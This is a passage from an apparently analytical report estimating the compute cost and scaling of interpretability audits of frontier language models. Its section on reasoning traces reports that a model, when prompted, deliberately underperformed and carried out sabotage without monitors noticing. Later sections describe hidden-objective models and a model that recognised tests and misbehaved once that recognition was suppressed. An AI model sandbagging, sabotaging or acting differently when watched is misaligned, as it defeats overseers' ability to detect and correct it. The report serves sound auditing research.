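Reasoning traces do have the advantage that an auditor can read them. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) report in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* that only a small fraction of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. If the text leads an auditor to the ten most important of 700 sentences, ten capped graphs cost at most about $700 in compute. Reading the graphs at one to two hours each costs $1,000 to $2,000, compared with $70,000 to $140,000 for all 700 (original calculations, using the wage assumed earlier).

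How useful a reasoning trace is to an auditor depends on whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues summarise earlier findings that models sometimes ignore changes to their input or invent elaborate justifications for an incorrect hint. Larger models may also rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. But some evidence suggests traces become more faithful on harder tasks, perhaps because the model needs to write down the steps.

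Internal evidence can help identify misleading traces. After selecting tokens, Shen and colleagues compare the graphs for each sentence with the written reasoning and treat a mismatch as a warning. Their detector was right 69 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, while a language model judging only the text was right 53 to 74 per cent. However, human annotators had labelled the traces using visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the benchmark can't show whether the detector would catch unfaithful traces that lack these signs, which are the ones auditors most need to find.

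The best recent evidence on a frontier model is less encouraging. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its trace, with a controllability score of 60.9 per cent compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, according to the news site Forkast. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

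OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. It found no sign of hidden messages in the traces, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, long traces would remain relatively useful. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as also reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", so the decline does not seem confined to short outputs. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the trace.

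Changes in architecture could make traces even less informative. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning becomes completely opaque. Looping need not change how much compute the dictionaries take relative to the model, because each extra pass adds work for both the model and the encoders. But it would move more of the reasoning into activations, and the auditor would have no text to show which activations to examine.

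An auditor can still use the trace to choose some sentences to examine, as long as other checks do not depend on its content. Running a one-layer dictionary over every token costs about a cent per trace and could flag a deception feature in a passage that seems innocent. Removing each sentence once costs about $6 and measures that sentence's effect on later text, whether or not its claims are true. Either check could miss reasoning that the model never wrote down and the chosen layer does not represent.

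## Cheaper methods and how much they save

The estimates so far mostly assume that an auditor trains standard dictionaries from scratch for each model. Many cheaper methods lower the cost only by a constant factor. Sparse kernels, for example, reduce it by at most a factor of six, however large the dictionary is. If audit overhead grows with model size, a constant-factor saving only delays parity. Labelling on demand can do better, because its cost does not depend on the size of the dictionary.

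The size of the models used in testing also matters. Researchers tested the new dictionary designs below on models with at most 3 billion parameters. Anthropic has already used some of the alternatives to dictionaries on frontier models.

### Dividing a dictionary among experts

Even with sparse kernels, a standard SAE has to compare each activation with every feature in the dictionary to find the active ones. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by splitting the dictionary into smaller ones called experts, as in a mixture-of-experts model. A router picks one expert for each activation, and the SAE computes only that expert's features. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all the experts equally.

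On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of standard SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute, but needed more features. With the same number of features, their error was higher, although the gap narrowed as dictionaries grew. This is partly because different experts learn their own copies of the same feature. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the features had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in a standard SAE. An auditor would have to label the copies too, which would offset part of the compute saved in training.

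If the tenfold saving held on the reference model, training the larger set of dictionaries (16 million features on each of 80 layers) would take about 10 per cent of the model's training compute instead of 105 per cent. If that saving also combined fully with the one from sparse kernels, the figure would be about 2 per cent. These are this report's own calculations, and they extrapolate far beyond the tests, in which the largest model was Gemma 2 2B, at a single layer. Switch SAEs also did worse on the outputs of MLPs and attention heads than on the residual stream.

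Whether the saving changes how the cost grows depends on the number of experts. For *F* features divided among *N* experts,

$$\text{compute per activation} \propto \text{width} \times \left(\frac{2F}{N} + N\right)$$

The first term is the chosen expert's encoder and decoder, and the second is the router. With a fixed number of experts, compute still grows in proportion to *F*. If the number of experts grows as the square root of *F*, compute does too. A dictionary of 16 million features split into 4,096 experts would then need about 2,700 times less arithmetic than a standard one (this report's calculation, which ignores sparse kernels). But Mudide and colleagues used at most 128 experts, and duplication increased with the number of experts, so square-root growth is only theoretical for now.

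Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the duplication in *Beyond Redundancy*. Their Scale SAE activates several experts at once and keeps the strongest features across all of them. It also amplifies each feature's difference from the average feature in its expert, by an amount learned in training. On the same layer of GPT-2, this reduced reconstruction error by 24 per cent and redundancy by 99 per cent compared with earlier expert-based designs. Activating more than two experts at once brought little further improvement.

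Xu and colleagues also found that Switch SAEs did no better than standard SAEs with the same compute, which contradicts the earlier result. The results may differ because the standard SAEs were different sizes. Mudide and colleagues used one with 24,576 features, while Xu and colleagues used one with 768, no more than the width of the layer. An auditor would not use an SAE that small, so the comparison by Mudide and colleagues is probably more relevant. Still, an auditor should not count on a tenfold saving until someone reproduces it on a larger model.

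### Storing fewer values per feature

In a standard sparse autoencoder's decoder, each feature has one value for every dimension of the activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses a decoder in which each feature has values for only a few dimensions, chosen at random before training, and reuses those values in the encoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, each feature has seven values instead of 2,048, so the decoder needs 293 times fewer values.

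At layer 12, this compressed dictionary recovered 84 per cent as much of the model's performance as a standard SAE did. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same width, it recovered only 61 to 63 per cent as much (calculated here from the published scores). Both results use the lenient measure that Gao and colleagues criticised, which compares the dictionary with zeroing the whole layer. On a small Pythia model, two language models also rated the compressed features less coherent, giving them an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for standard features.

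Training a standard SAE with fewer features is a simpler way to save the same space. When Mendoza-Smith matched the number of stored values, the small standard SAEs did slightly better on Qwen and clearly better on Llama. A different method of choosing the active features closed much of the gap, but it processed about 13,000 tokens per second instead of 1.8 million.

The measured saving is in storage, so it would matter most where memory is the main limit, as with cross-layer transcoders. On the reference model, the decoders of a cross-layer transcoder with one million features per layer hold about 33 trillion values. A 293-fold reduction would leave 113 billion, so the encoders, which hold about 800 billion, would take up most of the memory. This is an original calculation, and no one appears to have tested the design on cross-layer transcoders.

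The saving could also increase with model size. Seven dimensions per feature gave a 73-fold reduction at a width of 512 and a 293-fold reduction at 2,048. The results on Llama make it doubtful that seven dimensions are always enough, but if they were, decoder size would no longer depend on the width.

### Reusing a dictionary

Reusing trained dictionaries saves compute without changing their design. To make the chat dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind took user prompts from public datasets, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the base model's dictionaries on the resulting activations. Google DeepMind reports that the dictionaries converged faster from this starting point and that the chat features can be compared directly with the base ones. An auditor could therefore probably reuse many of the base features' labels.

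Suppose a developer releases five versions of one base model, and adapting a dictionary takes a tenth as many tokens as training a new one. (Both numbers are invented.) For the reference model with one million features per layer, training new dictionaries for all five versions would take about 8 per cent of the base model's training compute. Training one set and adapting it four times would take about 2.3 per cent. The next base model would need a new set, because its features will generally point in different directions. Reuse therefore reduces the compute needed per version but does not slow its growth from one generation of base model to the next.

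A reused dictionary may also lack the features that an auditor most needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which software agents investigated a model with a hidden objective. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit, but failed when the SAE's training data left out those documents. Similarly, a dictionary from an earlier version of a model might reconstruct ordinary text well but have no feature for something the model learned later.

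It's not clear how long a dictionary stays valid. Neither the transfer test by He and colleagues nor Gemma Scope 2 followed one dictionary through a long series of training checkpoints. Reconstruction error on a new version of the model is a poor test of validity, since rare features hardly affect that error.

### Linear probes

For a question that an auditor can state in advance, the cheapest tool is a linear probe. The auditor collects examples with and without some property, such as honest and deceptive answers, and records the model's activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction *w* and offset *b* that best separate the two groups:

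$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

A probe has one weight for each dimension of the activations, so almost all the compute goes into running the model on the examples. For the reference model, 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 2e18 FLOP, which costs about $4. Running the finished probe adds about one part in ten million to the model's forward pass. (These are original calculations.)

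A probe detects only the property shown in its training examples. Before training a probe to detect deception, for example, someone has to suspect deception and produce realistic cases of it, so probes suit only targeted audits. Adding another probe takes little compute, but each new property needs its own examples.

### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle is more flexible because an auditor can ask it any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one by fine-tuning a copy of the audited model. The auditor runs the audited model on a prompt and records its activations. The oracle then receives a question with placeholder tokens in it, and after its second layer the software adds a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

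$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added part as large as the original, so the oracle can read activations from different layers. It then answers in words.

Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens in total. In some examples, the oracle answered questions about a hidden system prompt or classified a text by its sentiment or truth. In others, it predicted the words before or after the recorded activations, which requires no human labels. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU-hours, on somewhat newer GPUs, for one with 70 billion.

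Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had learned a secret during fine-tuning. One set of models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method that examines the model's internals. The oracles' training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so an auditor can use one oracle on several fine-tuned versions of a model.

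GPU time rose ninefold between the two models, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continues, an oracle for the reference model would take about 130 GPU-hours. At the price assumed earlier, this is roughly $390, or 0.003 per cent of the cost of training the reference model (an original estimate).

The main problem is accuracy. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to check. An oracle can also guess the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so the auditor learns nothing more than they would by reading the text. The researchers improved the training data, used activations from five neighbouring layers and made the added activations stronger. The score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but they still describe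 the gains in capability as marginal. Even extra training on specific tasks did not make the oracles better than linear probes at those tasks.

An auditor can get more reliable answers by asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers in Bauer and colleagues' test were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they sampled ten answers per item and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right. However, this took ten times the compute and gave an answer for only 19.4 per cent of the items, so a rule this strict could easily discard an answer the auditor needs.

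### Turning activations into text

Natural-language autoencoders do not need a question. Like an SAE, each one compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a short passage of text. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activation. A second copy, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, rebuilds the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

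These descriptions have helped in a real audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In tests on the model with the hidden objective, agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause without access to the training data. SAEs trained on similar general text did not reliably help.

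For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs and raised the share of variance explained from 38 to 71 per cent. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, the reference model would need about 2,100 GPU-hours for one layer, or 0.05 per cent of its training compute. Covering all 80 layers would take about 4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for dictionaries of one million features. These estimates are this report's own and leave out the initial training on summaries.

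What an audit finds also depends on which layers it covers. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden objective, while one trained two thirds of the way through showed only individual biases.

The larger use of compute comes when an auditor runs the autoencoder. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so on the reference model, reading one token takes about 500 times as much compute as the model used to process it. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming that the SAE trains on 10 billion tokens and that each question to the oracle and its answer take 50 tokens. All the figures are original estimates for the reference model.

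| Method | Setup, as a share of the model's training cost | Reading one token, relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.00003% | 0.00001% |
| SAE with 1 million features, one layer | 0.05%, including recording | 11% |
| Activation oracle | 0.003% | 50 times |
| Natural-language autoencoder, one layer | 0.05% | 500 times |

At this rate, describing every token in a million reasoning traces of 20,000 tokens each would take about a third of the reference model's training compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in even one transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

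Sampling tokens makes this affordable but can miss relevant passages. The researchers used an autoencoder to describe 50 tokens from each test transcript and see whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found signs of suspicion above their estimated noise level in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned any suspicion. But in a blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, apparently because most sampled tokens were far from the relevant passage.

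Setting up these methods takes compute that grows more slowly than the compute used to train the model. If the number of training examples stays the same, an oracle's setup compute grows in proportion to the model's parameters. The model's training compute grows with the square of its parameters if its training data grows in proportion, so the oracle's setup compute, as a share of training compute, falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in model size. The same applies to probes and natural-language autoencoders. This is the report's own projection, and larger models may need more examples. Improving accuracy also takes a lot of compute, because the variance that an autoencoder explains rises only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

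An auditor gives up some certainty in return for the lower cost. A verbaliser can make false claims about the text, though they usually fit its general theme. It can also reason beyond what an activation contains, which a simple linear tool is less able to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods could find it.

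Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) uses a different tool, the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect a model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to express, whether or not it does so.

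Building such a lens would take about 2e20 FLOP by a rough estimate, or 0.003 per cent of training compute. This assumes that the auditor needs one backward pass for each of the reference model's 10,240 dimensions, on 1,000 contexts of 100 tokens. Each pass can supply the effects for every layer at once. MindBlog also reports that most of a model's processing lies outside the part it can express, so the lens could not support a comprehensive audit by itself.

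### Paying during training

A developer could instead train a model that is easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others, which makes circuits easier to trace. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that training such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of equal capability.

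Mack and colleagues propose a design that needs less compute and builds a dictionary of features into the model. Before each MLP, a bottleneck converts the activations into a few active features, and the MLP receives only the information in those features. The model computes each feature's direction rather than storing it, using whether certain sets of digits in the feature's binary number contain an odd or even number of ones. To find the active features, it scores a small starting group, then scores only the features linked to the best of these. In principle, the computation grows with the logarithm of the number of features, far more slowly than in a standard SAE.

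The model still takes longer to train, mainly because it learns less from each token. With 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 20 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took about 1.2 times as long to process, so training takes about 8 times as long. With 205 million parameters, it takes about 14 times as long. Both multiples are original calculations from the published measurements.

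This cost is a multiplier on training, whereas the cost of a dictionary is an audit bill that comes later. If equal capability takes *m* times as much compute, the extra cost is

$$(m - 1) \times \text{ordinary training compute}$$

and it grows exactly as fast as training does. At a multiplier of 8, an interpretable version of the reference model would take an extra 700 per cent of the ordinary model's training compute. Training GPT-4-sized dictionaries for all 80 layers would take 105 per cent. The developer would also have to pay before knowing whether the model was worth auditing, and could not save money later by examining only a few layers.

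A fair comparison has to measure the audit's compute against the training compute of an ordinary model of equal capability. The interpretable model takes extra compute to train, so using its own training compute as the denominator would make the audit look smaller. The auditor would still have to label features and trace circuits, but would not have to train dictionaries for the MLP inputs.

In return, the auditor would not have to worry about unexplained error at those inputs, because anything the MLP uses has to pass through the features. On three known circuits, Mack and colleagues also needed fewer feature edits than with ordinary SAEs to change the model's answer. But automated labels fitted the built-in features less well, and the design doesn't decompose attention.

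The fall in the multiplier from 14 to 8 is encouraging, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for the reference model, and the multiplier could be quite different for a model trained that long.

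## Projected overhead for models ten and a hundred times larger

No one has audited every layer of a frontier model, so a projection for larger models must combine measurements from many smaller studies with assumptions about growth. This section starts with dictionary training because it takes most of the compute in the earlier examples. All percentages for the reference model and its larger versions are original calculations. They depend on how fast the number of features grows and how fast the number of tokens needed to learn them grows, and nobody has measured either rate at this scale.

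### The combined formula

Let *N* be the number of parameters in a dense model, and suppose that:

- width and the number of layers each grow as *N* to the power 1/3
- training tokens grow in proportion to *N*
- features per layer grow as *N* to the power *a*
- the tokens for each dictionary grow as its number of features to the power *b*, and therefore as *N* to the power *ab*

The dictionary formula multiplies features, width and dictionary tokens for one layer. Multiplying by the number of layers as well gives

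$$\text{dictionary compute} \propto N^{a} \times N^{1/3} \times N^{ab} \times N^{1/3} = N^{a(1+b)+2/3}$$

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, or *N* squared. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{overhead} \propto N^{a(1+b)-4/3}$$

Overhead therefore rises with model size only if

$$a > \frac{4/3}{1+b}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters needs 100 times as much training compute, but its extra width and depth multiply dictionary compute by only 4.6. The number of features times the number of dictionary tokens can therefore grow about 22-fold before the audit takes a larger share of training compute. This puts the threshold for *a* at about 0.81 if *b* is 0.65, the value OpenAI measured on GPT-4, and at about 0.67 if *b* is 1.

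The table starts from the two sets of dictionaries for the reference model, which take 1.7 and 110 per cent of its training compute.

| Assumption | 10 times larger, from 1.7% | 100 times larger, from 1.7% | 10 times larger, from 110% | 100 times larger, from 110% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dictionary at every size (*a* = 0) | 0.08% | 0.004% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Features grow with width (*a* = 1/3, *b* = 1) | 0.4% | 0.08% | 24% | 5% |
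| Features grow with parameters (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.65) | 3.6% | 7.4% | 230% | 470% |
| Features grow with parameters (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 8% | 37% | 510% | 2,400% |

In the first row, audits add almost no overhead, but a dictionary that stays the same size probably covers a shrinking share of what the model represents as the model grows. The second row resembles the Qwen Team's practice of setting the number of features at a fixed multiple of the model's width. The last two rows assume that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a speculative inference from a theory about how models learn.

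The starting overhead matters as much as the growth rate. If it starts at 1.7 per cent of training compute, the overhead in the fastest-growing row equals training compute when the model is about 440 times larger than the reference model. The row above reaches that level at about 370,000 times. If the overhead starts at 110 per cent, it already exceeds training compute in both rows. Even with the full sixfold saving from sparse kernels, the overhead in the last cell would still be about four times the training compute.

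The experiments by Koriagin and colleagues were limited to small dictionaries, but they are a reason to take the higher value of *b* seriously. The number of distinct activations needed grew about as fast as the number of features, and training requires at least one token for each distinct activation. Replaying activations also seems to help large dictionaries less. In their fitted formula, the number of useful repeats is inversely proportional to the dictionary size raised to the power 0.526, so doubling the dictionary size cuts the number of useful repeats by about 30 per cent.

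For cross-layer transcoders, overhead starts to rise with model size at a lower value of *a*. Without sparse kernels, their compute grows by an extra factor of *N* to the power 1/3, so overhead rises if *a* exceeds 0.61 when *b* is 0.65, or 0.5 when *b* is 1. The smaller cross-layer transcoder for the reference model took 34 per cent of that model's training compute. If both exponents were 1, the equivalent transcoder for a model ten times larger would take 3.4 times the larger model's training compute.

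### If training data stops growing

The projections assume that the model ten times larger, with a trillion parameters, would train on 100 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The model a hundred times larger would need a quadrillion tokens, about 28 times Qwen3's total.

If developers kept adding parameters but trained every model on the same 10 trillion tokens, training compute would grow only in proportion to *N*, and

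$$\text{overhead} \propto N^{a(1+b)-1/3}$$

The threshold for *a* drops to about 0.20 if *b* is 0.65, and to 0.17 if *b* is 1. Even dictionaries that grow only with the width would then take a rising share of training compute, from 1.7 per cent to 3.7 per cent at ten times the parameters and 8 per cent at a hundred times. If features grew with parameters and *b* were 1, the dictionaries would take 80 per cent of the training compute at ten times the parameters and 37 times the training compute at a hundred times.

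That last case is probably too pessimistic. A model with ten times as many parameters but no new training text may not learn ten times as many concepts, so a plateau in training data would probably lower *a* as well, though nobody knows by how much.

### Labels, experts and traces

Labelling reduces the overall growth rate if the auditor can keep using the same labelling model. Labelling's share of training compute then rises only if *a* is above 1.67, and no evidence suggests that it is. If the labelling model has to grow in proportion to the audited model, the threshold is 0.67, the same as for dictionaries when *b* is 1. However, labelling starts at a much smaller share of training compute, 0.14 per cent for the smaller set of dictionaries.

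If the number of features grows with total parameters, mixture-of-experts layers raise total overhead, possibly by more than any other factor. This increase happens only once if the ratio of total to active parameters then stays constant, but the ratio rose from about 16 in Mistral Large 3 to about 20 in Mistral Large 4. With *a* and *b* both at 1, overhead grows as the square of that ratio, so the change alone would add about 50 per cent. Further increases in the ratio would raise overhead even if the number of active parameters stayed the same.

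Reading reasoning traces could push the total up or down. If the number of features grows in proportion to parameters and the auditor runs every layer's dictionary over the traces, the cost stays a constant share of training compute when the total number of tokens in the traces grows as the cube root of the parameters. That is slightly more than a doubling for each tenfold increase in model size. If the auditor builds a fixed number of complete attribution graphs, the length of each trace can grow at the same rate without raising the share. Trace length depends on how developers train a model and how hard its tasks are, so it could easily grow faster than that.

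### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, training compute grows 100-fold in just under three years, enough for a model ten times larger under the assumptions above. Another three years would be enough for a model a hundred times larger.

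The model ten times larger would take 6e26 FLOP to train, which is close to the roughly 5e26 FLOP used for Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it probably still tops the list because the developers of later closed models have not published their training compute, rather than because they returned to smaller runs. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the overhead for the models that auditors most want to examine.

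If *a* and *b* are both 1 and training compute grows fivefold each year, overhead would rise by about 70 per cent a year. It would go from 8 per cent, the figure for the model ten times larger, to 100 per cent in slightly less than five years. If *b* is 0.65 instead, overhead would rise by about 29 per cent a year and take 13 years to go from 3.6 per cent to 100 per cent. These projections are this report's own and assume that parameters and training tokens keep growing together.

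Growth in training compute may slow before then. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers should reach around 2027. Epoch AI also expects that within a few years the leading developers will use so many of the world's AI chips that they could expand only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute would take ten years instead of just under six. Slower growth would give auditors more time to develop cheaper methods, though it would not change the overhead for a model of a given size.

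### Reinforcement learning in the denominator

Developers now also increase training compute without making models larger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a large shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. It says pretraining has grown little since GPT-4, except for a tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI later retired. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

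Reinforcement learning lowers overhead if the dictionaries stay the same. When it takes *r* times as much compute as pretraining, total training compute is 1 + *r* times as large, and

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{\text{audit compute}}{(1+r) \times \text{pretraining compute}}$$

At *r* = 1, the reference model's 1.7 per cent falls to about 0.9 per cent, and its 110 per cent falls to 55 per cent. At least one product, the coding model Composer 1.5, has apparently passed that point. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that its developer, the software company Cursor, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for the model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Digital Applied is a vendor and its post is a secondary source, so this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Epoch AI describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin.

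The lower ratio would be partly misleading if reinforcement learning taught a model new concepts or goals, because a larger denominator doesn't make the auditor's work any easier. The auditor would then need to adapt the dictionaries or train new ones, and might also need larger ones. The behaviours that most concern auditors, such as exploiting errors in a scoring system, often arise during reinforcement learning.

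Overhead in dollars can also differ from overhead in FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that GPUs reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent during reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives a still lower range for reinforcement learning. A developer thus pays more per FLOP for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If dictionary training uses GPUs as efficiently as pretraining does, the audit's share of the total cost in dollars would be smaller than its share of the total FLOP.

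### The audit as a share of research spending

A developer's final training runs make up a small part of its spending on research computing. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the share for three companies, using company filings for MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The table converts three levels of overhead into shares of research computing spending, assuming one audit for each final training run and the same cost per FLOP. The last three columns are original calculations.

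| Company | Research compute spending | Final training runs | Audit at 1.7% overhead | Audit at 37% | Audit at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 12.3% |

Even at parity, auditing OpenAI's 2024 models would have cost about $500 million, a tenth of what the company spent on research computing. That is a lot for a safety measure, but a developer that spends several billion dollars a year on experiments could afford it. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of Hailuo 02, a video model that accounted for about 40 per cent of its estimated training spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12 per cent.

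The percentages measure spending, and research jobs tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final training runs. If audits ran as inefficiently as other research, they would cost more than the table's estimates.

Epoch AI, citing reports in The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. At the GPU price assumed earlier, the larger set of dictionaries for the reference model would cost about $14 million, a third of 1 per cent of that training budget, even though it takes slightly more compute than training the model. Anthropic's models are probably much larger than the reference model, so its dictionaries would cost more.

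### Repeated audits

The estimates above are each for a single audit, but developers may want to audit several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) during training, and then each release. The total overhead could grow quickly, since Anthropic published system cards for at least five models between April and December 2026, about one every two months.

If a developer audits six versions of one base model and trains new dictionaries each time, the reference model's overhead of 1.7 per cent becomes 10 per cent, and its overhead of 110 per cent becomes 660 per cent. For the model a hundred times larger, six audits at 37 per cent each would take more than twice as much compute as training. If the last five audits adapted the first set of dictionaries, and each adaptation took a tenth of the compute for training new ones (the invented figure used earlier), the six audits would take 56 per cent.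 Reuse could therefore keep the total for comprehensive audits below the compute used for training, provided that the adapted dictionaries don't miss what the model has learned since.

The number of audits would matter less if developers kept one base model for as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4o. But if each release had a new base model, its training run would also increase the denominator of the overhead ratio, so overhead per model would stay the same.

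### Delay

For a developer with a release date, the days an audit takes may matter more than its compute. If the audit uses its GPUs as efficiently as training does,

$$\text{delay} \approx \text{training time} \times \frac{\text{overhead}}{\text{share of the training cluster}}$$

If a training run takes 100 days, an audit with 8 per cent overhead would occupy the whole cluster for 8 days, during which the developer could not train anything else. On a tenth of the cluster, the audit would take 80 days, longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent releases. An audit that used as much compute as training would take 100 days on the whole cluster.

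The auditor can do much of this work before training ends by training dictionaries on a late checkpoint. Longer training runs make this easier. Adapting the dictionaries to the final model, the tests and the reading still have to wait until training ends.

Some of the work is also hard to split among more GPUs. Dictionaries for different layers can train at the same time, but each dictionary's training steps must run in order. At the pace of the *Gemma Scope* training step described earlier, 10 billion tokens take about 31 hours. In the fastest-growing case above, each dictionary for the model a hundred times larger needs a trillion tokens, which would take 127 days even if its larger training steps took no longer than *Gemma Scope*'s. Bigger batches would shorten this but might lower the quality of the features.

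Human review would also cause delays. The earlier sample of 30,000 rejected attribution graphs would take 30,000 to 60,000 hours to read, or 7 to 15 weeks for a hundred trained readers working 40 hours a week. A targeted audit with one dictionary and a few hundred transcripts fits much more easily between releases, which probably helps explain why developers have chosen targeted audits.

### Positions on affordability

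In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He does not estimate the cost, but repeated scans would make little sense if each one cost as much as training.

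Amodei also believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If each of the reference model's 80 layers needed a billion features, training the dictionaries at GPT-4's rate of 2,500 tokens per feature would take about 4,100 times the model's training compute. If the billion concepts were spread evenly over the layers with no repeats, each dictionary would need 12.5 million features and the total would be 64 per cent of training compute (original calculations). Even at the lower figure, complete scans would be hard to run routinely. Amodei's essay does not claim that a scan must decompose the whole model, and his goal would be easier to reach if a scan could find most problems without doing so.

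Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more pessimistic view of full decomposition. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had shifted from complete reverse-engineering towards specific safety problems. The team writes that near-complete understanding "still feel[s] far out of reach", partly because dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away. It also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

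*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives as its main example a targeted audit that needed very few resources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This simple method worked better than more complex ones. The best version needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. But the researchers already knew what to look for. DeepMind's team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody has thought of, which is largely the purpose of a comprehensive audit.

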